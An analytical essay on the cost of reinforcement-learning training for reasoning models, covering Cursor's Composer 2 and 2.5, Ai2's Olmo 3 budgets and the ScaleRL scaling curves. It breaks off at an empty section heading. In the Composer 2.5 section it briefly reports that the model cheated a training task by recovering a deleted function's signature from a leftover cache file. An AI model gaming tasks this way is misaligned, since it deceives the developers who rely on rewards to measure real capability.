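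In April Cursor was in talks to raise more than $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026). Prime Intellect had raised about $20 million when it trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 GPUs. Cursor was small compared with OpenAI and its $50 billion of computing for 2026, but its results are weak evidence of what a university or an open community could do.

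### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. In the first, continued pretraining, Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 to predict the next token in a large body of text, most of it code. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, which makes it about ten times the size of INTELLECT-3. Continued pretraining involves no rollouts, so all of it had to run on tightly connected GPUs.

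To test the value of this phase, Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same RL training. The better a copy had become at predicting code, the higher its reward after RL. This fits the evidence from 2025 that a model's knowledge before RL largely determines how much RL can achieve. Cursor therefore improved its base model before starting RL, which a developer with only enough money for rollouts cannot do.

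In the RL phase, each rollout was a simulated session in Cursor's product. The model could read and edit files, run commands, and search the code or the web. A session might take 50 turns. When the model's context window filled up, it wrote a summary of its work and continued from that. The final reward also applied to the summaries, so the model learned to write useful ones.

Cursor also removed the division by the group's standard deviation from the GRPO formula. Suppose every rollout in a group solves the task, but half score 1.00 and the other half score 1.01 because their code is slightly tidier. The standard deviation is 0.005, so standard GRPO gives the two halves advantages of −1 and +1, and the model learns as much from trivial differences in style as it would from an even split between success and failure. Without the division, the advantages are −0.005 and +0.005.

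The simulated sessions required a lot of infrastructure. Cursor ran them on ordinary processors in four regions, where its software can start more than 500 virtual computers a second in each cluster and run hundreds of thousands at once. It also ran a separate copy of its production servers so that the tools behaved as they do for customers. Cassano said that Cursor bought no environments from outside vendors because public code on GitHub supplies plenty of programming tasks. After release, Cursor kept updating the model every few hours, using signs that customers were pleased or annoyed. A small developer can also get tasks from GitHub, but it has no customers, so it cannot update a model this way.

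Some accounts say Cursor did 75 percent of the computing behind Composer 2 and 85 percent of that behind its successor, Composer 2.5, with Moonshot's pretraining making up the rest. These figures are unconfirmed, since they appear in neither the main text of the technical report nor the written announcement of Composer 2.5. A large share for Cursor is plausible, because Cassano described the continued pretraining alone as "almost" at the scale of pretraining.

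### Sending a trillion parameters through cloud storage

The run used about four clusters, one of which did all of the learner's work. Fireworks AI operated the machines that generated rollouts. Each update took 5 to 15 minutes, after which the rollout machines needed the new weights.

A full copy of the model takes up about a terabyte. On a 1-gigabit connection, it would take 2 hours and 13 minutes to arrive, and the learner would complete between 9 and 27 further updates in that time. Cursor avoided this by sending only the changed weights, as AuroraRL does, and by using ordinary cloud storage as the meeting point:

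1. Each GPU in the learner compares its part of the model with what it last uploaded, and uploads the compressed difference to a shared folder in Amazon's S3 storage service.
2. Each rollout cluster downloads the differences and applies them to its own copy, which then matches the learner's exactly.
3. The rollout machines pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new weights, then carry on with the sessions they had already started.

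Delivery usually took less than a minute, and a few minutes at worst, according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, who worked on the run. For INTELLECT-2, delivery took 14 minutes, though the model was about one-seventeenth the size.

With the storage service, the rollout clusters also need no connection to the learner. Fireworks AI recommends occasionally uploading a full copy of the model, and only the differences in between, so that a cluster can rebuild the current model from storage alone. In its example, this reduced the data sent between regions by about 94 percent over 50 updates, counting the full copies.

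Cursor reports that each update is a handful of gigabytes, while Dzhulgakov mentioned a reduction of perhaps 20 times, which would leave about 50 gigabytes. Precision may explain part of the gap, since Cursor ran much of the model in a 4-bit format and Fireworks AI notes that even fewer stored weights change at lower precision. Connections that any cloud company sells can handle either size.

Rounding errors were a harder problem. For each token, Kimi K2.5 uses 8 of 384 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters. The learner and the rollout machines do their arithmetic in slightly different orders, and the resulting rounding differences can change which expert ranks eighth. The learner might then adjust an expert that wasn't used to generate the token. Cursor had the rollout machines record which experts they used and the learner reuse most of those selections. Such mismatches are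 likely even at one site when the work is split between two companies' software, and few small developers have the engineers to fix them.

### How much of the work dispersal moved

Cassano said Cursor used several clusters because very large ones are hard to find. Dzhulgakov added that a cluster twice the size of Cursor's would have been significantly harder to find, and that rollouts can run on cheaper hardware. Cursor also ran rollouts on the GPUs that served its previous model, Composer 1.5, whenever customer demand was low. This capacity cost almost nothing extra, but it isn't available to a developer without a popular product.

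Cassano also said in the Sequoia Capital interview that rollouts need far less computing than people assume, and this weakens the case for dispersal. Generating a token takes one pass through the model. Training on that token takes the equivalent of three, one to run the model forward and two to work out the corrections. In theory, then,

rollout GPUs = learner GPUs ÷ 3

and rollouts would account for only a quarter of the total. They took 82 percent of the computing in INTELLECT-2 and 73 percent of the GPUs in INTELLECT-3. Cassano blames poorly optimized open-source software for ratios like these.

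His figure is a limit real runs will rarely reach. A GPU generates each rollout one token at a time, which leaves much of its capacity idle unless it generates a great many at once. The ratio also assumes that the learner uses every rollout. If half of them provide no training signal because every rollout in their group got the same score, generating rollouts takes two-thirds as many GPUs as the learner uses.

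Still, better rollout software eliminates much of the computing that dispersal would move to other sites. Dzhulgakov described the conventional split as one-third learner and two-thirds rollouts, so a learner with 10,000 GPUs would require 30,000 GPUs in total at a single site. At Cassano's ratio the total is 13,333. Efficient software would eliminate the need for 16,667 GPUs, leaving only 3,333 for dispersal to move elsewhere. Fireworks AI sells both the software and the scattered capacity, and the software may well have mattered more for Cursor.

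Judging by the same ratios, if Cursor had put everything in its one training cluster instead of dispersing the work, the learner would have had between three-quarters and a third of the GPUs, and the RL run would have taken between 1.3 and three times as long. That would have been a serious delay in a field where rivals release models every few weeks, but Cursor could still have trained Composer 2.

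### What the scores support

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares the model with its base model and its rivals on three tests. CursorBench uses tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. Terminal-Bench covers a wide range of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists mostly of isolated bug fixes in public projects. Where the table gives two scores, the model's developer reported the second.

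| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (base) | 36.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 | 65.1 / 73.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 / 75.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 64.8 / 77.3 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 75.8 / 77.8 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 59.6 / 56.2 | 66.9 / 73.3 |

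Composer 2 scores higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5, by 25 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. But Cursor ran Kimi K2.5 in its own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 0.7 points below Composer 2. Nearly all of the gain on that test could therefore come from the harness, and Cursor describes the two models' performance there as similar. On Terminal-Bench, the gain over Moonshot's figure is smaller, at 11 points, but still substantial.

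Composer 2 was trained in Cursor's harness throughout its RL, while its rivals were not. GPT-5.4's lead on Terminal-Bench is 13 points instead of 5 if OpenAI's figure is used. Cursor also gave GPT-5.4 zero on five Terminal-Bench tasks that OpenAI's safety filters blocked. These choices are defensible for a company that wants to know what its customers will experience, but they make Composer 2 look closer to the frontier than it was.

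GLM-5, an open-weight model from Z.ai that Cursor did not train, scored within about two points of Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench. According to Z.ai's figure, it scored within half a point on SWE-bench Multilingual. Only CursorBench shows a large gap between Composer 2 and the best open-weight models.

Cursor has good reasons to trust its own test more than public ones. The typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Public tests also leak into training data. But Cursor chose the CursorBench tasks, designed its RL tasks to resemble similar work, and used the test to guide development. Composer 2 was a narrow match in one specific domain, software engineering inside Cursor, which Cassano said was the only task the company cared about.

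### Best-of-K and the elicitation debate

Cursor's results also bear on Yue and colleagues' argument that RL only draws out what the base model can already do. Cursor tracked the average score and best-of-K, the best result from K attempts at the same task, which is close to the pass@k measure that Yue and colleagues used. Both rose throughout the RL run, on CursorBench and on a separate set of held-out tasks. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, a summary published by Cursor, says this suggests that the model was learning new ways to solve problems.

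The strength of this evidence depends on K. Suppose RL raises the chance of solving a task from 1 percent to 10 percent per attempt, without making any previously impossible task possible. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 15 to 81 percent, but over 256 attempts it rises only from 92 percent to nearly 100. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models overtook RL-trained ones only at large numbers of attempts, so a rising best-of-K at a small K would not contradict their results.

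The result counts against the stronger claim that RL narrows what a model can do, at least at the values of K that Cursor tested. It also comes from the kind of run that Yue and colleagues thought might escape their limit, a very large one with many rounds of interaction. But Cassano's description is closer to their view. He said that continued pretraining widens the range of what the model might write and that RL then sharpens it, partly by teaching the model to act as an expert instead of a student. He also said that after the quick early gains, further improvement takes a lot of computing, and that this is when the model starts to reason. If he is right, low-budget runs end before the model starts to reason, which is the most valuable part of the training.

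### Composer 2.5 and a moving frontier

Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5 again. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, harder environments and new learning methods. The model had begun to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program passes the original tests. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by finding a leftover cache file and working out its format to recover the signature of the deleted function.

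Cursor also added hints at the points where a rollout went wrong. A single mistake among hundreds of steps, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, would hardly affect the final reward. In that case, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools just before the mistake, recorded how the list changed the model's probabilities, and trained the model to match those new probabilities without the list.

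By July 2026, Cursor had moved to a new version of its test, CursorBench 3.1, which added planning, code review and bug finding.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Max | 72.9 | $18.02 |
| GPT-5.5, Extra High | 64.3 | $4.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Max | 63.8 | $7.59 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | $0.55 |
| GLM 5.2, Max | 54.6 | $3.11 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7 | $1.92 |
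| Composer 2 | 52.2 | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9 | $0.87 |

Composer 2.5 scored 11 points above Composer 2 and 31 above the base model that both started from. This strongly supports the optimistic view, because Cursor kept finding large improvements in a base model that anyone could download. Composer 2.5 again matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at an eighth of the cost per task, and Opus 4.8, at a fourteenth.

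The costs use published token prices, and Cursor sets its own, so a thin profit margin would also make Composer look cheap. But part of the saving is real, since Composer 2.5 used only a fifth as many tokens per task as Opus 4.8. Composer 2's training had already penalized wasted effort:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the penalty grows by 2 points as x rises from 0 to 3, and by the same amount as x rises from 8 to 15. The penalty therefore discourages extra work on quick jobs while still allowing long rollouts when a task needs them.

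The same results show how quickly Cursor could lose its position. Fable 5 scored almost 10 points higher than Composer 2.5. Composer 2 had fallen slightly behind both GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's own coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code. About four months after its release, Composer 2's only remaining advantage over these two models was its price.

The computing behind Composer 2.5 also makes it a less clear example of a small firm's success. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, later renamed SpaceXAI, was to supply tens of thousands of GPUs for the model, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Doolpa. If it did, Cursor had already moved beyond scattered rented capacity before the acquisition.

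### The SpaceX model and the acquisition

Cursor and SpaceXAI announced a partnership in April 2026. Cursor said in its Composer 2.5 announcement that the two companies were training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. They had access to Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre with the equivalent of a million H100s.

On June 16, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor, and Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described the new model at a conference. It had 1.5 trillion parameters, had been trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, and was a general model rather than one specialized for coding, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026).

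This was almost certainly Grok 4.5, which the companies released on July 8. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* gives a lower figure of "tens of thousands" of GB300s. The two figures may be compatible, since one GB300 module contains two GPUs. Cursor's contribution included trillions of tokens of data on how programmers and AI agents work with code. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, the model was trained on this data after its initial pretraining, so the process resembled Composer 2's, with a new base model in place of Moonshot's.

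Grok 4.5 has no comparable CursorBench score. *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that Cursor accidentally trained the model on an earlier copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage on the test. Cursor left Grok 4.5 out of the published results and removed the data for future models. The episode shows how easily a private test can leak into training when the same company runs both.

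Grok 4.6 followed on August 12. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) lists a longer training run, which used an AI-generated dataset, among the main improvements. The model scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests from many domains. 9to5Mac reported that this equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was one point below Fable 5. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) says SpaceX had been stuck in the second tier until then. On that index, Grok 4.6 came very close to matching the frontier in general ability, which Cursor had not attempted with either Composer model.

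SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase two days later and released Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The future of the Composer line is less clear. In July, Cursor promised more models of Composer 2.5's size, but by early November the menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and not Composer.

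### Did Cursor need the giant cluster?

Optimists can point out that Cursor reached the coding frontier before it had access to Colossus. It had no pretrained model of its own and no single site large enough for the training run it wanted. It improved a free open-weight model on one cluster, rented capacity elsewhere to generate rollouts, and within months had a product that competed with models from companies with far more computing power. Cursor deliberately started from an existing model. Cassano said that starting with pretraining would have taken much longer to produce anything useful.

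On the pessimistic reading, Composer 2 was a brief success that Cursor could not sustain alone. When the purchase closed, Cursor (2026) said the benefit was access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, which would let it build stronger models that also cost less to run. Truell had argued in June that scale was the only remaining protection against competitors, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026). He had just agreed to sell his company to the owner of a giant cluster, so he had reason to emphasize scale, but he also knew better than any outsider how far Cursor could get without such a cluster.

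The sale is imperfect evidence that Cursor needed the cluster. SpaceX paid $10 billion more than the valuation under discussion in April, and owners may accept such an offer even when their company could continue alone. Cursor also changed its goal from training a coding specialist to training a general model. Cassano had already hoped that future Composer versions would use Cursor's own base model, and dispersed RL does not reduce the cost of pretraining one.

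The pessimistic reading is more convincing for general models than for coding. Composer 2.5 matched all but the best model on Cursor's test without a new base model, and an independent Cursor might have kept that up for as long as Moonshot and others released stronger base models. A company of Cursor's size would find it much harder to afford the compute for a general model. At the March price for an H100, renting 100,000 GPUs for a year costs about $2.1 billion, roughly the amount Cursor had been trying to raise.

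## What universities and non-profits can afford: Olmo 3 and ScaleRL

Cursor was small only compared with the leading labs. A university group would be lucky to have a hundred GPUs to itself, and a large non-profit might have a thousand. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has published an unusually detailed account of what RL costs at that scale, along with the data and code behind its Olmo 3 models. A study called ScaleRL measured how a model's performance rises as an RL run gets longer.

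Ai2 spent about $200,000 on its final RL run, which a well-funded non-profit can afford. It spent more than ten times as much finding out what to run. ScaleRL is a less clear example of what academics can do, because most of the work was done at Meta, although six of its nine authors list a university affiliation.

### The bill for Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. The figure covers everything from pretraining to the first RL run, because Ai2 trained its own base model. It excludes the research, which Ai2 did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying the recipe to the larger model.

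*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) also counts the research. Its totals combine the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, and the costs below use the same $2 rate.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs only | Share spent on experiments | Cost of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% | $8.1 million |
| Later base training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% | $5.0 million |
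| Fine-tuning on examples | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | $0.6 million |
| Training on preferred answers | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% | $0.1 million |
| RL | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 91.8% | $2.8 million |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% | $16.7 million |

The full cost is about six times the published figure. It is equivalent to 339 days of work for the whole 1,024-GPU cluster, so Ai2 needed a large site for most of a year rather than 56 days. Experiments used a share of the computing similar to what Denain and Wu estimated for three companies, which suggests that a smaller developer doesn't avoid this expense.

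Rollouts made up 64 percent of the RL hours. If scattered GPUs had generated all of them for a third less, Ai2 would have saved about $600,000, or 3.6 percent of its total cost. A developer that skipped pretraining and did the same RL work on somebody else's base model would save the same amount from a bill of $2.8 million, or 21 percent.

### Three more weeks of RL

The first RL runs for the 32-billion-parameter model took about five days, including at least a day lost to instability. After releasing the model in November 2025, Ai2 continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result in December as Olmo 3.1 Think. The extension comes to

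224 GPUs × 24 hours × 21 days = 112,896 GPU-hours

or about $226,000. According to Data Phoenix, it added more than 5 points on AIME, 4 on a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic, and more than 20 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The 20 points are the most impressive of these, though instruction following is also easy to practise, because software can check whether an answer has, say, exactly three paragraphs.

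Morrison and colleagues list a slightly lower figure for this model's RL stage, 95,900 GPU-hours or $192,000, perhaps because they exclude downtime. Both figures are in the same range as those of much richer developers. DeepSeek reported 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 140,000 for the RL stage of NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron.

The run would have suited dispersal fairly well. Rollouts used 68,500 GPU-hours and the learner 27,400, which fits a split of 160 GPUs for rollouts and 64 for the learner. The learner's GPUs spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for rollouts. In principle, 16 GPUs could have done the same work if they had enough memory for a 32-billion-parameter model and its training data. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the longest ran to 32,768. Morrison and colleagues found that adding rollout GPUs only partly reduces the waiting,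 because a batch isn't complete until its longest rollouts finish.

### Level with open models of its size, far behind closed ones

Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3.1 Think with open-weight models of similar size. In the table, Qwen 3 VL is a version of Qwen 3 that also accepts images, and the last column shows the model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B | R1-distilled 32B |
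|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 79.5 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 23.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 61.8 |

Olmo does well in mathematics and very well at following instructions, but is the weakest of the four in science, perhaps because Ai2 trained it on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. INTELLECT-3 and the cheap reproductions of early 2025 also fell short in science.

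The comparison includes no closed models. By Google's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro, released in the same month as Olmo 3, was about 17 points ahead of Olmo 3.1 on AIME 2025 and 34 points ahead in science. But Olmo 3.1 scored slightly above o1 on AIME 2024, so Ai2 had reached a past frontier in competition mathematics about a year after OpenAI. The model directory page *OLMo 3.1 32B Think* lists the model 173rd on Text Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

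INTELLECT-3 was trained from Z.ai's base model and scored ten points higher than Olmo 3.1 on AIME 2025, for perhaps $2 million of GPU time. A developer with little money that wants a high score should start from the best base model it can download. Ai2 has a different aim. It publishes its pretraining data, so anyone can check whether test problems were in it, which outsiders can't do for Qwen. It also released versions of its 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL directly from the base, on problems screened for overlap with the earlier training data. Researchers can use these to study RL without the doubts that surround the Qwen results.

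Ai2's most recent releases are much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) describes five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, intended for research on modest computing. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches for information and writes up what it finds. Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments that Ai2's software generates automatically. Automatic generation could lower the cost of environments for other small developers, but Ai2 is not trying to match the leading labs in general with either release.

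### The ScaleRL curve

Before ScaleRL, a developer had little basis for guessing what a longer RL run would achieve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems, measured the share of attempts that succeeded on them every 100 steps, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

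pass rate after C GPU-hours = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. M is the midpoint, the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its total gain. B measures efficiency, and a higher B means a steeper climb around the midpoint.

Suppose two recipes both start at 25 percent and have a B of 2. One learns faster, with a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, but has a ceiling of 50 percent. The other has a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 61 percent, which is what Khatri and colleagues found for their own recipe.

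| GPU-hours | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.5% | 32.2% |
| 2,400 | 46.3% | 46.2% |
| 8,000 | 49.6% | 58.9% |
| 16,000 | 49.9% | 60.4% |

A group that could use only 1,000 GPU-hours for each trial would pick the quick recipe, which is the worse choice for any run longer than 2,400 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues found real cases like this, where a method that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours doubles the compute for the slow recipe but adds only 1.5 points, so a poor group can stop early and lose little.

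Some choices change the ceiling, while others mostly affect how quickly a run reaches it. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, because it reduced the rounding differences between the rollout machines and the learner. Cursor had to deal with similar differences. Longer rollouts and larger batches also raised the ceiling, though both slowed the early part of the run. How a recipe normalizes advantages, which Cursor changed for Composer 2, made little difference.

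A better base model helped more than a longer run. With the same recipe, Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model after a sixth of the RL compute. This agrees with the other evidence that the starting model largely determines what RL can achieve.

Khatri and colleagues also tested how far to let the learner get ahead of the rollout machines, and a limit of eight updates worked best. This is encouraging for dispersed training but hard to reconcile with Ruan and colleagues' result, in which accuracy fell after delays of only two to four steps. However, the two studies used different models and training recipes.

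### Pricing 400,000 GPU-hours

The ScaleRL study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200s, which are much faster than H100s, so Ai2's $2 rate is too low for them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) prices its experiments at $14.208 an hour for a B200, a chip of the same generation, on AWS. A cheaper provider or a long contract might bring that down to $4, though this figure is an assumption.

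| Work | GPU-hours | At $4 | At $14.208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early training, before the curve fits reliably | 1,500 | $6,000 | $21,000 |
| One early trial | 4,000 | $16,000 | $57,000 |
| One long comparison run | 16,000 | $64,000 | $227,000 |
| The longest run | 100,000 | $400,000 | $1.4 million |
| The whole study | 400,000 | $1.6 million | $5.7 million |

Suppose a professor has a three-year grant of $600,000. Most of it pays students and other staff, leaving $100,000 for computing. At $4 an hour, that buys 25,000 GPU-hours, enough for one long comparison run and two early trials. The whole ScaleRL study would take the computing money from 16 such grants. Much larger grants exist, but donors usually give them for a specific purpose. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to develop a climate model.

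Many academics use university clusters instead of renting. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) examined roughly the top 50 American research universities. Their shared clusters typically have a few hundred to a few thousand machines, and the survey classed installations with more than 100 GPUs as large. University capacity has been growing by about 18 percent a year, compared with 43 percent at national laboratories and 78 percent in industry. A cluster with 100 GPUs, running nothing else, would take 167 days to supply 400,000 GPU-hours. A research group with a 5 percent share of that cluster would need nine years, and longer if the GPUs were older than Meta's.

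*LinMix* (2026), a more ordinary project that studied how to mix pretraining data, reports using about 51,000 GPU-hours on another recent Nvidia chip, about an eighth of ScaleRL's total. A third of *LinMix*'s hours went to preliminary work, failed jobs and other computing that does not appear in the paper.

Spending is an imperfect measure of how much computing academics can use, because a university cluster may cost them little or nothing. In a 2023 survey, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that academics spent less on computing than AI researchers in industry but reported similar levels of hardware use. Most of the academics did not name computing as a major reason they might leave for industry. But the survey predates reasoning models, and long RL runs have since raised the amount of computing a competitive experiment needs.

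Institutions like Ai2 can also lose the people who know how to run these experiments. GeekWire reported in March 2026 that Ali Farhadi was stepping down as head of the institute, which had roughly 200 staff. It also reported that Microsoft then hired him and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who both co-wrote *Olmo 3*, along with others from Ai2 and the University of Washington.

### Copying a recipe and finding one

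Ai2 spent 1.41 million GPU-hours on RL, at a total cost of $2.8 million. The final runs used 115,000 of those hours, so a group that knew exactly what to do could repeat them for about $230,000, a twelfth of the total. One ScaleRL run with the finished recipe takes 16,000 GPU-hours, a twenty-fifth of the study's computing.

Copying a published recipe costs little because someone else has already paid for the mistakes made in developing it. For example, finding out that the higher-precision last layer mattered took runs of thousands of GPU-hours, but using it requires only a small software change. Such a recipe helps every small developer, and probably helps most of them more than a one-third cut in the price of rollouts would.

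But recipes don't transfer perfectly. Ettinger and colleagues say RL theory is still too weak to predict the right settings for a new base model, so they have to run several experiments each time. A group that copies Olmo's recipe onto a different model should expect to pay for some of these experiments. It also has to choose what to copy, since published recipes differ and each looks best in its own paper.

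A copied recipe is also at least as old as the paper that describes it. If the leading labs keep better methods private, a university that copies the best public recipe will only match what those labs could do in the past. To get ahead, it would have to pay for its own search for better methods, which its budget is least able to cover. Academics can still find cheap methods that others missed, such as s1's training on 1,000 examples, but they can test far fewer ideas at full scale.

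### How far prediction helps a poor group

ScaleRL's forecasts don't reach very far ahead, which limits how much a group with little money could save by using the curve to find the best recipe in small trials and borrowing or renting a large cluster only once. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the result at 16,000. They used the first 50,000 to predict 100,000 for the longest run, and 16,000 to predict 45,000 for Llama 4 Scout.

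A group that wanted to forecast a 100,000-hour run in the same way would first need to complete half of it, which would cost $200,000 at $4 an hour. The forecast might save the other $200,000, but a group with a $100,000 budget still couldn't afford the run. Nobody has shown that a few hundred GPU-hours can predict the result of such a run. Khatri and colleagues leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours when they fit a curve, because including them makes the fit less stable.

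Prediction is better at ruling out bad recipes than at choosing between similar ones. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings that varied by about 2 percentage points, so the 9-point gain from higher precision is clearly real. A 1-point difference between two recipes could be luck, and settling it would take repeated runs that a poor group can't afford. Some recipes also became unstable only after about 4,000 hours, so a shorter trial would have missed the problem.

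The curve also describes one base model, trained on one set of problems and tested on similar ones. Khatri and colleagues saw scores on AIME 2024 rise along with the predicted pass rate, and the method worked for programming when they trained on it together with mathematics. They left it to others to study fully how the results generalize and to try RL on tasks with many rounds of interaction, the kind that Cursor used. A university could use ScaleRL to plan a run in mathematics with some confidence, but it would be guessing if it planned one for a coding agent.

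### Public computing

American public programmes are adding capacity that could help with these costs. The best known is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the National Science Foundation gives researchers access to computing. In September 2026, the foundation announced an operations centre to widen that access (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the centre together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

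In August, NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs. If it were all spent on GPUs at $2 an hour, the money would buy 50 million GPU-hours, enough for six projects the size of Olmo 3. But the hubs also have to serve many sciences and train a workforce, so RL for reasoning models will probably get only a small part of the money.

More new capacity arrived in the autumn. In October, Georgia Tech (2026) opened Nexus, an AI supercomputer for researchers across the country. Internet2 (2026), which runs a network for American universities, worked with Cisco to add AI machines to the National Research Platform, a system that pools hardware from many campuses. In November, NCSA (2026), the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, joined the Schmidt Science Computing Network.

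Of these, the National Research Platform comes closest to the scattered capacity that dispersed RL needs. But it is hard to name a reasoning model that was trained in a large RL run using computing from either the platform or NAIRR. In 2026, the most informative research runs on scattered machines were still the fairly small ECHO-2 and AuroraRL tests.

However, public computing has already contributed a lot to Olmo 3. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee, to generate training data. Frontier's chips are slower than H100s, and Morrison and colleagues count these hours separately from the 8.34 million. Based on electricity use, a rough guide at best, the work was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100-hours, more than all of the final training runs combined.

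Part of that work was filtering problems for RL. Ai2 used Frontier to generate attempts at each problem, then discarded the problems that its model already solved too often to learn from. This is very similar to generating rollouts, and Ai2 did it far from its training cluster in Texas, on another manufacturer's chips. Filtering doesn't need new weights after every update, so slow connections and staleness hardly matter. A university with time on a public supercomputer could do the same for its own RL run, and would then need fewer rollouts from the GPUs it has to rent.

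## The RL budgets of OpenAI, xAI and other leading developers

Ai2's final RL run cost about $200,000, roughly what DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero. A non-profit could match that figure because RL for reasoning was new and nobody had spent much on it yet. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. In the same passage, which Epoch AI quotes, he said companies were already working to raise their spending to "hundreds of millions and billions".

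The leading labs then increased their RL compute about tenfold from one model to the next. They can't keep up that pace, because RL soon takes up much of the training budget and can then grow only as fast as that budget. By that point, one RL run costs far more than a small developer can raise. A developer with a hundredth of a leader's budget would need about two years to reach the leader's present level if every year that level became five times cheaper and the developer's budget doubled. Cutting its costs by a third through dispersal would save about nine weeks.

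### Tenfold increases in 2025

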